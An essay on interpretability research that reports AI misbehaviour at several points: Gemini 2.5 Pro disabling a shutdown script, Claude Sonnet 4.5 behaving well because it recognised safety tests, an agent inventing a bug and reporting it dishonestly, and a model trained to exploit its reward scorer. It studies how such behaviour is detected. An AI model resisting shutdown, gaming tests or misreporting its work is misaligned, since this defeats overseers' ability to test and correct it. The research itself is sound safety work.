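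The paper's most surprising prediction depends on much less of the theory. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when asked to reflect should change how it behaves when it isn't asked. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during tasks. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score when reporting on this work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it is consistent with a privileged set as well as a workspace.

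The name explains least about which tasks need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say that flexible tasks do and automatic ones don't, but they can't predict which kind an unfamiliar task will be. They also suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a language model if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would be true whatever the experiments showed, much like the student's remark about opium.

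A failed intervention raises a similar problem. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may have found the wrong directions for them. Either explanation is compatible with the theory, so the failure can't count against it yet. But if the second is right, swaps should work once someone finds better directions for numbers, and researchers can test that.

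## Do practical uses of a measurement need an explanation?

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses problems that it considers important for the safety of future AI, and judges its research by measurable progress on them. The team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged other researchers to make the same change. Some replied that this change would draw the field away from finding out how networks work. The two sides disagree about the aims of research and about how far researchers can rely on a measurement when nobody knows why it works.

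### Google DeepMind's reasons

The team argues that models are now capable enough to show behaviour researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognising a safety test and behaving better in it. Attempts at full reverse engineering, including the team's own, made disappointing progress. Sparse autoencoders still rebuild activations with significant errors, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.

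A project in the new style starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should indicate progress towards it. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one group could train a model to have a hidden aim and another could try to discover it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. They may also explore out of curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time limit in advance and looking for a proxy task when it ends. The team aims for two weeks but says the ideal length varies.

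The team's leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector, the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

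The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how accurately a given number of features could rebuild an activation, but nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, summed up the results in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. He said that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that linear probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

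In another project, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They didn't need to examine activations, because the model's written reasoning suggested that the cause was two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

This result is an explanation by James Woodward's standard, since it shows what would have happened if the instructions had been clearer. The team doesn't object to explanations, and counts successfully predicting something from a hypothesis as a proxy task. It describes reverse engineering as one bet among several. It doesn't want all work on it to stop, but wants to judge that work by what people can do with the results.

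### Research without a foreseeable use

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to choosing research by its expected benefits. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. They might have worked on something else if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

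A few months earlier, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) had defended deep theory with similar examples. People considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption used it, and information theory irrelevant until digital communication did. Such examples show that theory can become useful unexpectedly, but they don't show how often this happens, because we forget the obscure fields that never became useful.

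Potts concedes that he can't cite a comparable success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit or activation responsible for the sycophancy. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on extensive behavioural testing for now. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail, which he considers inevitable.

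The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), is more worried about research that tries both to understand a network and to improve a metric. Researchers can do either without the other. Suppose a group studies activations but continues only with projects that beat simpler methods at a practical task. It will drop a project that revealed how a model represents deception if a better prompt reduces deception just as well. Studying activations also takes more work than changing a prompt, so such projects start at a disadvantage. yogesh therefore advises researchers to commit to one of the two aims.

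The worry seems justified when a metric can improve for many reasons, but less so when the task tests understanding. For example, a researcher needs some idea of what causes a behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it, although that idea may concern only the prompt and not the network.

### Research that leads to decisions

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call interpretability research actionable if its findings lead people to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They judge how actionable the research is by how precisely the action is described and how well it has been tested. Their checklist includes comparing the result with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). This is a demanding standard, because in one benchmark those methods often steered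 language models better than interpretability techniques did. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on the subject, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues still want exploratory research, and one of their examples supports the commenter who mentioned Newton. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory in which a pattern in the input retrieves stored content. They recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop ways to edit what a model has learned without retraining it.

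The position paper also argues that applications are good for science, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. An application supports a finding only if the application would probably have failed had the finding been false. Successful steering often doesn't meet this condition, because a vector can change a model's behaviour even if its label is wrong.

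### A model that always answers yes

A probe that outperforms a model's own answers is useful in practice because people could consult it when the model is wrong. Researchers often say that such a model knows more than it shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) investigates where the information gets lost between the activations and the answer.

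Language models were asked whether a conclusion followed from given premises. The 1,200 questions came from 30 logical structures, each written for 20 topics. Half the conclusions were valid, and half were invalid because of a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen invalid one. The probe scored 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

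They then tried the margin, a measure that requires no probe. It is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", and the model answers "YES" whenever it is above zero. The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information was still present at the output. But every margin was positive, so the model always answered "YES". Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has a margin of 2.4. The model answers "YES" to both, but it would answer both correctly if the threshold were raised from 0 to 2.93, the average value that the researchers fitted. Raising the threshold increased accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures that weren't used to choose it.

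Larger models in the same family had less to gain from a probe:

| Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle model's, partly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading the margin avoided that problem too. The probe still did slightly better at every model size, and it was right on 63% of the 82 questions that the middle model got wrong.

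These results support starting with simple methods. Changing one number at the output recovered most of the smallest model's knowledge. Someone who went straight to the activations could have missed this and concluded that the knowledge was hidden inside the model. In another experiment, where models wrote their own conclusions, the probes had no demonstrable advantage. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did.

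Much of what the probe detected was how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. But for invalid conclusions that used the same words and only swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so at least in those cases it must have detected something about whether the conclusion followed.

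### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show how useful a measurement can be when nobody can trace how it arrives at its result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, which sees only the description, tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers trained them together to reduce the average squared error, L, and reported

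share of variance explained = 1 − L / (error from always guessing the average activation).

The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This goal doesn't require readable text, since two networks could in theory develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained the copies on ordinary summaries and penalised them for drifting too far from normal language. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, which is evidence against a private code.

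The descriptions helped when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Well before the reply, the descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, so it didn't matter that nobody knew how the autoencoder had produced them.

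Using the descriptions to measure a model's internal state is harder to justify. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as showing evaluation awareness if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses met this criterion on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, two (4%) met the criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

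Nobody can check directly whether a model "suspects" a test, so the researchers altered conditions that should affect that suspicion. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate at which descriptions revealed awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic never increased the rate. But in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did. Even tokens right beside an explicit remark about testing had descriptions that didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

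The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read, and training didn't improve this. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at several tokens are more reliable than those that don't. But these patterns come from statements that can be checked against the text, and they may not hold for statements about what the model is planning or suspects. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. The paper acknowledges that the method can't identify which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model copy that writes the description might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

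yogesh concludes from these limits that the method fails both as understanding and, potentially, as a safety tool. That seems right about understanding, but too harsh about safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its responses. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the agent could discover this aim without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

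The two copies started from the altered Haiku, so their information about its aim may have come from their own weights rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the weights also came from the suspect model, but it makes the result much less informative for a researcher who wants to know what the activation represents. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text about some of the model's odd habits but not about the aim behind them, so an auditor who had tried only that layer could have missed the aim.

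### Trusting a measurement in new conditions

The best practical argument for explanations is that they can help predict how a measurement will perform in conditions nobody has tested. Suppose a shop uses the review classifier's sentiment probe to find angry customers, and the probe has been 94% accurate for a year. If it works by detecting words about refunds, it may fail once the shop stops offering refunds. Someone who knows what the probe responds to can foresee this, while someone who knows only its accuracy has no particular reason to expect a problem. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post proposed this kind of foresight as a mark of scientific approaches to AI safety, saying that if they work, we will know in advance.

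The small model that always answered "YES" provides some evidence. A threshold of 2.93 worked on new logical structures, so someone who didn't know why it worked might have used it with any question about logic. But Villuri and colleagues believed that the question's wording determined how far the margins lay from zero. If so, a fitted threshold should work for new structures but only for some new wordings. When they transferred thresholds between wordings, accuracy was 77–83% where the margins lay at similar distances from zero and 63–75% where the distances differed widely.

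Explanations can fail in new conditions too. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, answer labels and option order for five models, in 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). In the other 30, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid, and the explanation failed. In one arrangement, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, and changing the threshold could not fix that. Google DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini resisted shutdown had a similar limit. When another group gave the clarified instruction to several of OpenAI's Codex models, some still resisted occasionally.

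Broad testing also revealed where the threshold account worked and where it failed. A pragmatist could have tried the fitted threshold on many wordings and recorded where it worked, without asking why. This is a good reply when researchers can reproduce the conditions of use and recognise a failure. Such testing is probably enough for a probe that sorts customer reviews, since the shop can keep checking samples by hand.

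Even then, an explanation can reduce the number of tests. If the explanation is the margin's distance from the threshold, researchers can inspect the margins for a new wording without running a complete experiment. In this study, they could set a new threshold at the median margin without labelling any answers, because they knew that half the conclusions were valid. They would still need to know some of the correct answers to detect a reversed ranking. Outside an experiment, people rarely know how often "YES" is the right answer, so they usually couldn't set the threshold this way.

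Broader testing helps least when the test itself may change the behaviour, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well because it recognised the tests, so it would also have behaved well in any further tests it recognised. The 8% measured after subtracting the vector is a useful estimate of how the model would behave in real use only if the subtraction removed its awareness of the test and did little else. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers such side effects a central difficulty. Subtracting other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which vector the researchers chose.

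People may be able to fix a behaviour they can observe without knowing why the fix works. In Sonnet's case, the researchers had no independent way to observe the correct rate of misbehaviour, so they needed at least a partial explanation of what the vector did. One check would be to subtract the same vector in situations that the model doesn't take for tests. If misbehaviour rose there too, subtracting the vector would be doing more than hiding the test from the model.
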